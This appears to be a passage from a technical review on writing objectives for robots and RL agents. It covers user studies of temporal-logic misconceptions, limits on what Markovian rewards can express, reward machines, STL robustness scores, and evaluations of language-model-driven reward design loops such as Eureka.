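| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| US logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| UK students on a temporal logic course, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| UK students on the same course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a temporal logic symposium, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% |
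| US engineering students before any lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| The same class after one lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

Part of the gap between reading and writing may come from the grading. A formula is either equivalent to the right answer or not, but someone who translates "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" has only copied the formula into words and may not understand it. Some of the English sentences were also ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" can mean that blue must be off first, and 18 of the 2021 students' formulas fitted a reasonable reading that the researchers had not intended. Without those 18, the students' writing error rate would fall from 47% to about 41%, still far above their 23% for reading. All eight groups did worse at writing than reading, although the questions were not matched for difficulty.

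This matters because a designer has to write the formula before anyone can read it.

### The commonest misconceptions

The examples below use one more connective, "next", written ○φ or X φ, which means that φ is true at the following step.

| Intended meaning | Mistaken formula | Correct formula | Run that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | red ⇒ ♢blue | □(red ⇒ ♢blue) | Red comes on at the second step and blue never does |
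| Red is on at exactly one step | ♢(red ∧ ○□¬red) | ¬red U (red ∧ ○□¬red) | Red flashes twice, then stays off |
| Red stays on until blue comes on, if it ever does | red U blue | (red U blue) ∨ □red | Red stays on forever and blue never comes on |
| Red stays on until blue comes on, then goes off | red U blue | red U (¬red ∧ blue) | Red stays on after blue comes on |
| Red is on, and then green | red ∧ green | red ∧ ○green | Red alone at the first step, green at the second |
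| Green is on for a while or not at all, then off for good | □green U □¬green | green U □¬green | Green is on for two steps, then off for good |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was **leaving out "always" (□)**, with 64 cases over the last three rounds. A formula without a temporal connective describes only the first moment of a run. Suppose the tray robot's designer wants it to move slowly near beds, but writes "near a bed ⇒ slow" without the □ in front. The robot starts at the loading point, where there are no beds, so the formula is true whatever the robot does later and has no effect on the controller.

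**"Eventually" can refer to any moment.** In the second row of the table, people want "eventually" to refer to the first time red comes on, so that the formula checks what follows. But the formula is true if any moment fits, and the last flash always does. Both students and researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

For φ U ψ to be true, ψ has to happen at some point. The everyday English "until" doesn't require this. Someone who promises to wait until the bus comes has kept the promise even if there is no bus. About half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students in the last round read "until" in this weaker way. Others assumed that φ must stop when ψ begins. The "until" in the tray formula doesn't require that either, so the robot may tip the tray or keep it level once it has arrived.

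**People put the right condition at the wrong moment.** They wrote "and" for "and then", or applied the second half of an "if … then" to the next step instead of the current one. Apart from a missing or added "always", this was the most frequent mistake when the researchers translated formulas into English.

One mistake is to add an extra "always", as in "always green until always not green", which sounds natural in English. If □green holds at any moment, the light must stay green forever after, so the formula is true only if green is off from the start. Similarly, a designer who put an "always" inside the first half of the tray formula would require the robot to hold the tray level forever.

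People also have trouble with finite runs, and every recorded trajectory is finite. The follow-up tested a version of LTL for finite runs with the formula □(red ⇒ ○(¬red ∧ ○red)), which makes red blink on every second step once it comes on. No finite run in which red ever comes on can satisfy the formula, because each red step requires another one two steps later. Seven answers didn't account for this. One of them explained the blinking correctly but added only that the run must have at least three steps.

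### Does the formula guarantee a win?

Designers have to validate a formula, which means deciding whether every run it allows would be acceptable. This is harder than judging one run. Siu and colleagues tested validation with a simplified game of capture-the-flag on a grid, in which a blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red players.

The 62 participants first learned the rules and the notation, and practised with feedback. Each then saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL specification for the blue team's moves, and chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some plans that satisfy it lose, or no plan can satisfy it. They earned $0.67 for each correct answer, and the best scorer earned an extra $25.

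On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants leaned towards "valid". They were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Accepting an invalid specification is the more dangerous error, because the specification allows failures. The tray formula from the hospital example is easy to misjudge this way. A reader who pictures a robot carrying soup to the ward finds that the formula fits, and has no reason to picture one that arrives and tips the tray onto the floor.

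When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the single-run answers from the earlier LTL study, they found a weaker form of the same bias. People had more trouble recognising when a run violated a formula than when it satisfied one.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident in their answers, and no less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful. Thirteen is a small group, but the result matters because a confident expert who approves a faulty specification may well be the last person to check it.

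Participants had difficulty with more than the notation. Each specification appeared in one of three formats: a raw formula, a decision tree, or text that replaced the symbols with English words and put each condition on its own line. Participants liked the text best, but they were not significantly more accurate with the text or the tree than with the raw formula. Longer or more deeply nested formulas did not produce significantly more errors either, although all the formulas were fairly short, with at most 49 symbols.

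### Making people draw the runs

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them look for more may help. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this with 55 people and a similar game, in which a blue agent must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

One group judged whether each specification was valid without drawing anything. The other two had to draw runs on the grid first, a teaching method known as active learning. They had to draw three runs that satisfied the specification and won before calling it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost before calling it invalid. In one of these two groups, software checked every run against the specification and rejected those that violated it.

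| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the differences between the groups were not significant. This accuracy can't be compared with the 45% in the earlier study, where people had three answers to choose from. Each group had only about 14 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight who had stopped trying, so the results are consistent with either a ten-point gain or none. They do rule out a dramatic improvement, even though people who drew runs spent about twice as long on the task.

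The drawings suggest two separate problems. Without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy, so many people had misunderstood what it allowed. Understanding a specification was also not enough to judge its validity. When a specification was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They had found three winning runs and concluded that the specification allowed no losing ones, although a single losing run is enough to make it invalid.

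One participant described a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot could not get caught while satisfying the specification, the only thing left to check was whether it would reach the goal in time.

### Would experience or a real task help?

Training makes some difference. The UK students who took a course built around temporal logic got 92% of the answers right on the LTL test from the first study, while the US engineering students got 64% right on almost the same test after a single lecture. The UK students had chosen the course, so they may have been better at logic to begin with. Experience does not eliminate errors, since the researchers at the symposium still got a third of their formulas wrong, though some of them answered under time pressure. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity with formal methods,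 but they tested few experts.

Targeted practice might work better than lectures. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor in which each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception. When a learner picks one, the tutor displays a run that exposes the mistake. By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong, and the missing "always" was again the most common mistake. Prasad and colleagues did not measure whether people improved as they used the tutor. Training is mainly a remedy for designers, since a hospital cannot expect its nurses to take a course in logic.

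A fair objection to all these experiments is that the tasks are artificial. No participant knew the system well or had a colleague to ask, and most had no software for testing a formula. A bad answer cost them a dollar or two at most. A nurse who has watched the tray robot for a month might spot a bad rule that a stranger would miss.

Real work has its own difficulties, though, because specifications for real robots are usually much longer than those in the experiments. Knowing the subject can also mislead readers. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Vinter on Z, another specification language, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned real-world things. A nurse who reads "the tray stays level until the robot arrives" would naturally assume that it stays level afterwards too.

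Experts also make such mistakes in real projects. Reimann and colleagues were translating an international standard for testing automated vehicles into STL, to find dangerous events such as a car cutting in too closely. Most of their first formulas were trivially true of some recordings, including those in which two cars were already too close at the start, so they had to add a condition that the scene begins safely. This is one team's account, so we can't infer from it how often such errors happen.

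### Ready-made patterns and structured English

Many requirements have the same few shapes, so a designer can choose a tested formula from a catalogue and fill in the blanks. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published a well-known set of such specification patterns in 1999, based on examples from industry and research. Menghi and colleagues later compiled patterns for robot missions from hundreds of requirements in ordinary language. Structured English goes one step further and gives each pattern a fixed sentence, so that the author picks the sentence and software supplies the formula. The tutor by Prasad and colleagues uses sentences of this kind for its questions:

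| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Whenever A holds, eventually B will hold | □(A ⇒ ♢B) |
| There will always be a point in the future where A holds | □♢A |
| Eventually, it will never be the case that A holds | ♢□¬A |

A designer could use the first pattern to write that whenever the corridor is blocked, the robot eventually calls for help. The pattern contains the outer "always", so the designer cannot forget it. A pattern for "exactly once" would prevent the mistake with "eventually". But the designer could still pick the wrong pattern, or overlook that "eventually" sets no deadline and would allow the robot to call for help the next day.

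There are therefore good reasons to expect patterns to help, but the experiments above offer little direct support. The closest test is the text format used by Siu and colleagues, which did not significantly improve accuracy. However, that format put existing formulas into words and did not ask people to write requirements from a menu of sentences. Czepa and Zdun compared how well people understand LTL and specification patterns, but Greenman and colleagues point out that the comparison does not explain why learners struggle with LTL.

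English wording can also mislead. Electrum, a specification language that uses words in place of symbols, originally used "after" for "next". Students then wrote "Red after (not Red)", as one would in English, and the software accepted it with a different meaning. The researchers changed the word to "next_state", which seems to have helped, and the maintainers of the related language Alloy agreed to make the old mistake produce an error message. Formulas that fit no pattern are even harder to put into words. The tutor translates one of them as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which is no easier to read than the symbols. Language models can write smoother sentences, but Prasad and colleagues decided against them because a wrong translation would mislead students.

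### Debuggers that produce an example

Another kind of tool leaves the formula unchanged and generates a run that satisfies it. The user judges whether the run is acceptable instead of working out what the formula allows, and an operator can often do this without knowing any logic.

Reimann and colleagues used a tool of this kind, called STL Debugger, on their traffic formulas. Their first definition of danger was too loose. The debugger produced an example that counted as dangerous although the two vehicles were too far apart to affect each other. They replaced it with a definition based on the distance a car needs to brake safely if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The debugger can also compare two versions of a formula by finding a run that satisfies the old version and violates the new one.

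The same method would expose the fault in the tray formula. The designer asks for a run that satisfies the formula and also tilts the tray by more than 10 degrees at some point:

$$\big[(\text{tilt} \le 10 \wedge \text{gap} \ge 1)\ U_{[0,120]}\ (\text{dist} \le 0.5)\big]\ \wedge\ \Diamond_{[0,180]}(\text{tilt} > 10)$$

If the designer asks for a run in which the tray tilts, the tool can only return one where the robot reaches the ward and then tips the tray, because the formula forbids tilting before arrival. Any nurse would reject that run. But the designer has to suspect the problem to ask for that example, and without such a request the tool might produce many ordinary deliveries.

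To get around this, Hurley and colleagues suggest having software use STL's robustness value to pick runs that only just satisfy the formula. In the tray example, the robot might arrive after 119 seconds, or pass a person at barely more than a metre. Such runs are good for checking the numbers in a formula, but they are less certain to reveal a missing condition, since a robot can comfortably satisfy every written condition and still race past a bed.

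The evidence for debuggers so far comes from the experience of Reimann and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the tool. Siu and colleagues also propose displaying examples alongside a specification, and Greenman and colleagues suggest it for the mistake with "eventually", but neither group tested whether the examples make people more accurate. The experiment with drawn runs did not test this either, because participants had to think of the runs themselves, and most did not deliberately look for runs in which the robot would fail.

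## What can a reward or a temporal logic formula not say, even when written correctly?

Even a careful designer may find that no reward or temporal logic formula expresses a requirement correctly. Most reward functions are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A temporal logic formula covers a whole run but can only be true or false of it. Each restriction rules out things that an operator might reasonably want.

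### A robot that should keep to one side

Suppose the hospital robot passes two junctions on every trip, first A and then B, and can keep left or right at each. The nurses don't mind which side it uses, as long as it's the same at both, so that they know where to walk. They accept left-left and right-right, and reject the other two combinations.

No Markovian reward expresses this wish. For left-left to beat left-right, keeping left at B must earn more than keeping right, but for right-right to beat right-left, keeping right at B must earn more than keeping left. Both can hold only if the reward at B depends on what the robot did at A, and the robot's state at B doesn't include that.

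The junctions are a small version of an example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They consider three ways to state a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies**, such as the two that the nurses accept.
- **An ordering of policies**, which might rank some as great, some as good and some as bad.
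- **An ordering of trajectories**, for wishes such as reaching the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point within 20.

For each of the three, they prove that some tasks in some environments have no Markovian reward. Sometimes a reward does exist under a looser reading of the task, in which acceptable policies must score above the others but need not score the same. Suppose the nurses accept any trip on which the robot keeps left at least once. A reward that makes left-left, left-right and right-left equally good must give both sides the same value at each junction, so it makes right-right just as good. But one point each time the robot keeps left gives left-left 2 points, left-right and right-left 1 each, and right-right 0, so all three acceptable policies score above the bad one. The same-side rule has no Markovian reward even under the looser reading.

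### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also provide a procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. It works for any finite environment, provided the designer knows the probability of every transition. For a set of acceptable policies, it has four steps:

1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy visits each state on average, counting later visits for less if there is discounting. A policy's return is the sum of these visits multiplied by the rewards, which are still unknown.
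2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and all the others from step 2 to fall short of it by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for solving such sets of equations and inequalities, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

If the largest ε is above zero, the rewards express the task. For the two junctions, the largest ε is zero because one inequality requires left to earn more than right at B and another requires the opposite.

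Abel and colleagues ran the procedure on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets don't much resemble what people actually want, so a hospital can't use these results to estimate how often it would meet the problem.

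The procedure also has limited practical use, because a designer who knows every transition probability could often calculate a good policy directly. A reward that works in one building also may not work in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

### Fairness, gambles and ways back

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require a reward to rank all policies as the operator would, not just put the best one first, because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy. Three kinds of task mostly have no Markovian reward that meets this standard.

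The first kind has several objectives. Suppose the robot serves two wards, and the head nurse wants the worse-served ward to do as well as possible. One policy makes ten punctual deliveries a day to the first ward and none to the second, another does the reverse, and a third makes four to each. The nurse ranks the third policy highest. With equal weights for the two wards, it scores 8 and the others score 10, and unequal weights favour one of the others even more. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum. It therefore can't express strict priorities, or limits such as "as fast as possible, provided the robot gets too close to someone on fewer than one trip in a hundred". A designer may find a penalty that happens to produce the right behaviour in one corridor, but would have to search again for a busier corridor.

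Attitudes to risk are also hard to express. An operator might prefer a policy that always scores 5 to one that scores 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the second has the higher average. Economists model this preference by applying a function such as the square root to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can have this effect across all conceivable trajectories, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more, which covers nearly all practical cases. Two rewards that rank all those trajectories the same way can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. Whether a gamble is sensible depends on the score so far. A robot that is 30 seconds ahead of schedule has less reason to try a risky short cut than one that is late, but a Markovian reward gives both the same amount for taking it. Training still maximises an average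 if the designer raises the penalty for a crash.

In the third kind of task, the operator cares about what the robot could do as well as what it does. For example, a hospital robot that cannot open doors might need to "always be able to return to the start". For any one building, the designer could list every place with no way back and penalise entering it, but the list would be wrong in a different building. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works everywhere. They note that LTL can't express this requirement either, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run. Computation tree logic, which describes the futures that branch off from each moment, can express many requirements of this kind.

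These results concern what a single Markovian reward can express. A controller may still be able to learn the tasks that such a reward can't capture, and Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms for strict priorities, limits, risk and avoiding side effects.

### Giving the reward a memory

One defence of rewards is that the designer can put more information into the state. If the robot's state at junction B includes the side it used at A, a reward of one point for using the same side again expresses the nurses' wish exactly.

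*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method. A reward machine is a small diagram of states, separate from the states of the robot. Events that the robot detects, such as "has reached the ward", move the machine from one state to another, and each machine state has its own reward function. In the main example, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward and moves to a second state when the agent picks up the coffee. In the second state, reaching the office gives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the run without reward.

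The reward now depends on the past, but adding the machine's state to the agent's state makes it Markovian again, so ordinary learning algorithms still work. The same-side rule needs a machine with three states: not yet at A, kept left at A, and kept right at A.

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can allow the robot three interruptions to staff per trip, but it can't base a reward on a count of interruptions that has no upper limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) adds that classical reward machines can output only fixed numbers, not rewards that vary by chance.

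Memory can also help express risk aversion. If the state includes the points earned so far, the designer can give a reward at the end of the run equal to the square root of the total, although a reward machine would have to round and cap the total. But the designer can't use a record of a single run to enforce a limit on the average over many trips, or to tell whether a door would have let the robot back out. The designer also has to know in advance which events to record, and the robot needs sensors that detect them.

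### How far does a run satisfy a formula?

Temporal logic has this kind of memory built in, since a formula describes the order of events. But "true" and "false" give a learning algorithm little to work with, because a robot that misses the ward by a metre and one that never sets out both fail. STL's robustness value, written ρ, distinguishes between them. For a simple condition it is the margin by which the condition holds, and the connectives combine the margins:

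$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi\wedge\psi) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi),\rho(\psi)\big)$$

"Always" takes the smallest value in its time window and "eventually" the largest. Consider the last four seconds of a delivery, with the rules that the robot must always stay at least a metre from people and must eventually come within half a metre of the handover point:

| Second | Nearest person (m) | Margin (gap − 1) | Distance left (m) | Margin (0.5 − distance) |
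|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 | −2.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The distance rule has a robustness of 0.4, its smallest margin, so the robot always kept at least 40 centimetres more than the required gap. If the person had been 0.7 metres away at second 2, the robustness would have been −0.3. The arrival rule has a robustness of 0.1, its largest margin. The two rules together have a robustness of 0.1, the smaller of the two values.

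In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used robustness directly as the reward. They trained a simulated arm to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles, and a real robot to place toast. The simulated arm learned faster and ended up with better policies than it did with hand-written rewards. However, they judged the policies by robustness, which favours those trained to maximise it. Robustness also depends on the whole run, so in their method the reward arrives only at the end.

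### Progress that the minimum hides

Because "and" takes the minimum, the worst condition determines the score and improvements elsewhere have no effect. Here are three early training runs of the tray robot, with the margins for arriving, keeping a metre from people and keeping the tray within 10 degrees of level:

| Run | Arrival (m) | Gap (m) | Tilt (degrees) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
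| Stops far from the ward, drives roughly | −20 | −0.6 | −8 | −20 |
| Stops at the same place, drives carefully | −20 | 0.5 | 4 | −20 |
| Gets halfway there and hits somebody | −10 | −1 | −8 | −10 |

The careful run scores no better than the rough one, and the run with the collision scores best. The minimum also compares margins in metres with margins in degrees. Rescaling the margins would fix the unit mismatch, but the score would still depend only on the worst condition.

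Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They looked for a better way to score "and", and proved that three desirable properties cannot all hold at once:

- The score is positive or zero exactly when every condition holds (soundness).
- Conditions with equal margins get that margin as their joint score.
- The score changes smoothly, without kinks.

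The proof needs only two conditions. If one margin is zero and the other is positive, a sound and continuous score must be zero, because it must change sign when the first margin does. So when both margins are zero, raising either one alone leaves the score at zero. A smooth score would therefore also have zero slope when both margins rise together. But by the second property, the score must rise to 0.1 if both margins do.

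Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up some smoothness and designed a score that stays close to the minimum but still rises when any of several equally bad conditions improves. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two regions, with 25 training runs per setting. With the new score, the learning algorithm succeeded 20–25% sooner than with the minimum. But without extra guidance about where to explore, it found a workable solution in only 60% of runs with the new score, compared with 84% with the minimum.

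Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, gave up soundness instead. Their score is close to an average of the margins, minus a penalty when the margins are far apart. They argue that a reward only has to guide training towards good behaviour, and they check the finished controller with ordinary robustness. On six simulated robots, controllers trained with their score travelled furthest. The humanoid covered 26.8 when trained with the new score and 6.7 with the minimum. Five of the robots had safety conditions, which these controllers met in at least 99 of 100 test runs. The comparison somewhat favours Singh and Saha's score, because they tuned its settings on these robots but took the settings of two rival scores from earlier papers.

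Averaging also lets good margins offset a violation, which a designer may have chosen logic to prevent. A run with margins of −0.3, 4 and 4 scores about 1.2 under Singh and Saha's formula, although the robot came 30 centimetres too close to someone. Shadowing may not be the main obstacle to learning, either. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) cites a comparison of several such scores in which the steepness of the learning signal mattered more.

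### From formula to automaton to reward

Another approach doesn't use margins. The dissertation *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, 2023) describes the steps that most algorithms for learning from formal specifications share. Software translates the formula into an automaton, a state diagram like a reward machine, that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. It then combines the automaton's states with the robot's, attaches rewards to the transitions, and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the result.

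Suppose the robot must collect a tray from the kitchen and then reach the ward, without entering the isolation room on the way:

$$\neg\text{isolation}\ U\ \big(\text{kitchen} \wedge (\neg\text{isolation}\ U\ \text{ward})\big)$$

The automaton needs four states, and any event that the table leaves out changes nothing:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tray | Reaches the kitchen | Carrying | 0 |
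| Carrying | Reaches the ward | Done | 1 |
| No tray, or carrying | Enters the isolation room | Failed | 0 |

Without discounting, the expected return is the probability that the robot satisfies the formula. Formulas whose truth can't be determined from any finite run, such as "keep returning to office 1 forever", need more elaborate rewards, and the expected return may then only approximate that probability.

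A reward of 1 at the very end is sparse, so the robot still needs hints, but software can derive them from the automaton and keep them separate from the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the automaton as a small decision problem, calculate the value of each of its states, and use those values as potentials for reward shaping. These hints leave the best policy unchanged, and the designer doesn't have to invent a bonus for picking up the tray. Anyone checking the task can read the table without the hints. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, likewise designed a language for control tasks and an algorithm that compiles it. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, proposed using software to translate many such languages into a common form, reward machines.

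The structure can also speed up learning. A robot that enters the ward without a tray gets no reward, but Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm replays the same step as if the robot had been carrying one, so the robot learns how to finish the task before it has ever carried a tray. A variant that trains a separate policy for each transition can be less reliable. In the coffee example, it learns to go to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would make the whole trip shorter.

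According to Jothimurugan's dissertation, the number of training samples existing algorithms need rises rapidly with the size of the specification, partly because the rewards are sparse.

### Goals without a deadline

Many reward problems have a guarantee, known in advance, on how much experience is enough. It is usually a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a risk δ, and after a certain number of samples the learned policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples depends on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

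Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability from a bounded number of samples only if the LTL formula can always be judged true or false within a fixed number of steps. Neither "eventually reach the ward" nor "never enter the isolation room" meets this condition, because after any number of steps, a robot that has not reached the ward may still reach it, and one that has stayed out of the isolation room may still enter.

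Their argument uses two environments that look alike. For example, a robot could be in a lobby with two unmarked lift buttons. One takes it to the ward and the other to a basement it can never leave, but each press works only with probability *p*. Otherwise nothing happens and the robot can press again. In a second building, the buttons are swapped. In either building, a robot that keeps pressing the ward button eventually reaches the ward with probability 1, however small *p* is, while one that keeps pressing the basement button never does.

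Until a press works, the robot can't tell which building it is in, and can only guess. The chance that at least one of *N* presses works is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples:

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For a risk of 10%, the robot needs at least 161 presses if *p* is 0.01, about 1,600 if *p* is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so whatever number of samples the designer chooses, some building would need more. When Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms on environments like this one, they needed more samples as *p* fell.

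A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has only 120 presses and *p* is one in a million, even the right button succeeds just 0.012% of the time, so a policy that picks the wrong one is still within any reasonable tolerance of the best. If *p* is large enough for the choice to matter, a moderate number of samples is enough to identify the right button. Discounting has a similar effect, because a success in the distant future is worth very little. The tray formula has a 120-second window and one-second steps, so it avoids the problem described by the theorem.

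The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible environment, but a robot may still learn "eventually reach the ward" in an ordinary hospital. A guarantee becomes possible again if the designer knows that no relevant event is rarer than, say, one in a hundred. The designer can also set a deadline, use a discounted version of the logic, or accept an algorithm that reports a provable bound on how far its policy is from the best, even if it sometimes can't give a useful one.

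### Which wish goes into which language?

Rewards suit goals the operator would trade against each other, such as accepting a few seconds' delay for a smoother ride. A plain formula can't express such a trade. The tray formula treats arrival after 90 seconds and after 119 seconds as equally good, and a gap of 99 centimetres violates it just as a collision does. Once the robot has come too close to someone, the formula is false for the rest of the run, so training a controller only to make it true doesn't reward being careful with the next person.

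Temporal logic is better than a reward for expressing prohibitions and the order of events. "Kitchen before ward" takes one short formula. In a reward, a ban on the isolation room becomes a penalty, and entering the room can still give a higher total reward if it saves enough time.

A designer can also use a reward and a formula together. In the experiment by Varnai and Dimarogonas, the algorithm minimised the robot's energy use and added a penalty for runs that violated the formula. For the tray robot, the formula could cover the order of the stops, the deadline and the forbidden room, while the reward weighs speed against a gentle ride. The nurse would still have to say how many seconds a gentler ride is worth.

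## Can a language model turn plain instructions into a correct objective?

A language model can draft a reward function or a temporal logic formula directly from the nurse's sentence. First drafts often fail, so methods for generating rewards usually train a controller on each draft, examine its behaviour and revise the code. Human designers use the same trial and error, but these methods automate most of it.

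### How the loop works

Ma and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with a program called Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) divides the process, which most later methods share, into five steps:

1. **Write.** A language model receives a description of the task and information about the simulator, often its source code. It writes several candidate rewards as short Python programs.
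2. **Check.** Software tests whether each program runs. A later method, CARD, also checks whether a new reward scores earlier successful runs above failed ones.
3. **Train.** A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each candidate.
4. **Score.** Eureka uses the benchmark's own measure of success. Other methods show images of the run to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and ask it for a rating.
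5. **Select and revise.** The program keeps the best candidate, or several good ones, and gives the language model feedback for the next round.

In one Eureka run, the language model wrote eight reward functions from the same description of a task in which a simulated arm had to press a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Eureka kept the best and showed the model how the values of its terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training. The model then revised the reward code.

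*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards from such methods match or surpass expert-written ones on standard movement and manipulation tasks. But before Eureka can search for a reward, someone has to write a score for the finished behaviour. For the tray robot, the designer would need a test of whether a delivery was good, including whether the robot passed the beds at a suitable speed.

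### Few refinements clearly help

Researchers have proposed many changes to the loop since Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, compares six methods (Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA) on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve, which evolves several groups of candidates side by side, did best on three of the four sets of tasks, and RDA did best on the humanoid robots. No other method consistently beat the rest.

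The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD where they applied. Only four clearly helped:

- giving the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- testing each policy as it was when it earned its highest return, instead of at the end of training.

Other choices, such as adding tips on reward engineering to the prompt, had no clear benefit. A small search over simple changes to RDA then produced two new methods that outranked all six published ones.

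The generated rewards did not become more like those supplied with the benchmarks. Across ten tabletop tasks and four methods, the distance between generated and supplied rewards fell significantly over five rounds in one of the 40 task-method combinations and rose in ten. Being closer to the supplied reward did not predict a better score. The loop can therefore find a reward that trains well without recovering the one a human designer wrote. Its success is evidence only about the behaviour that the score measures.

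Gross mistakes seem to be rare, at least on familiar tasks. During development, the researchers checked whether each new reward gave an expert policy more points than a random one. All of the roughly 600 candidates passed.

### Completing a task and doing it as expected

To find out what the scores missed, two of the study's authors rated 257 video clips from 22 tasks on five-point scales. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The clips came in random order without the name of the method, but the raters knew the purpose of the study.

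Their completion ratings matched the benchmark score well on some tasks and poorly on others:

| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation between completion rating and score |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks for a robot arm | 79 | 0.78 |
| Simple moving and balancing robots | 41 | 0.57 |
| Care tasks, such as feeding or scratching an itch | 70 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 67 | 0.26 |

The humanoid results were the most one-sided. Of 73 naturalness ratings, 70 were the lowest possible score, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reward supplied with the benchmark, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the problem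 was the benchmark's reward.

A policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch also scored well on the supplied reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from a video. On the care tasks, the raters gave higher completion scores than the benchmark did, often because they could not see whether the tool was touching the patient.

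The two raters helped design the study and cannot represent nurses or patients. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83), and those correlations come from only 17 and 24 clips. But the conclusion that a flailing humanoid is not walking properly hardly depends on a larger sample.

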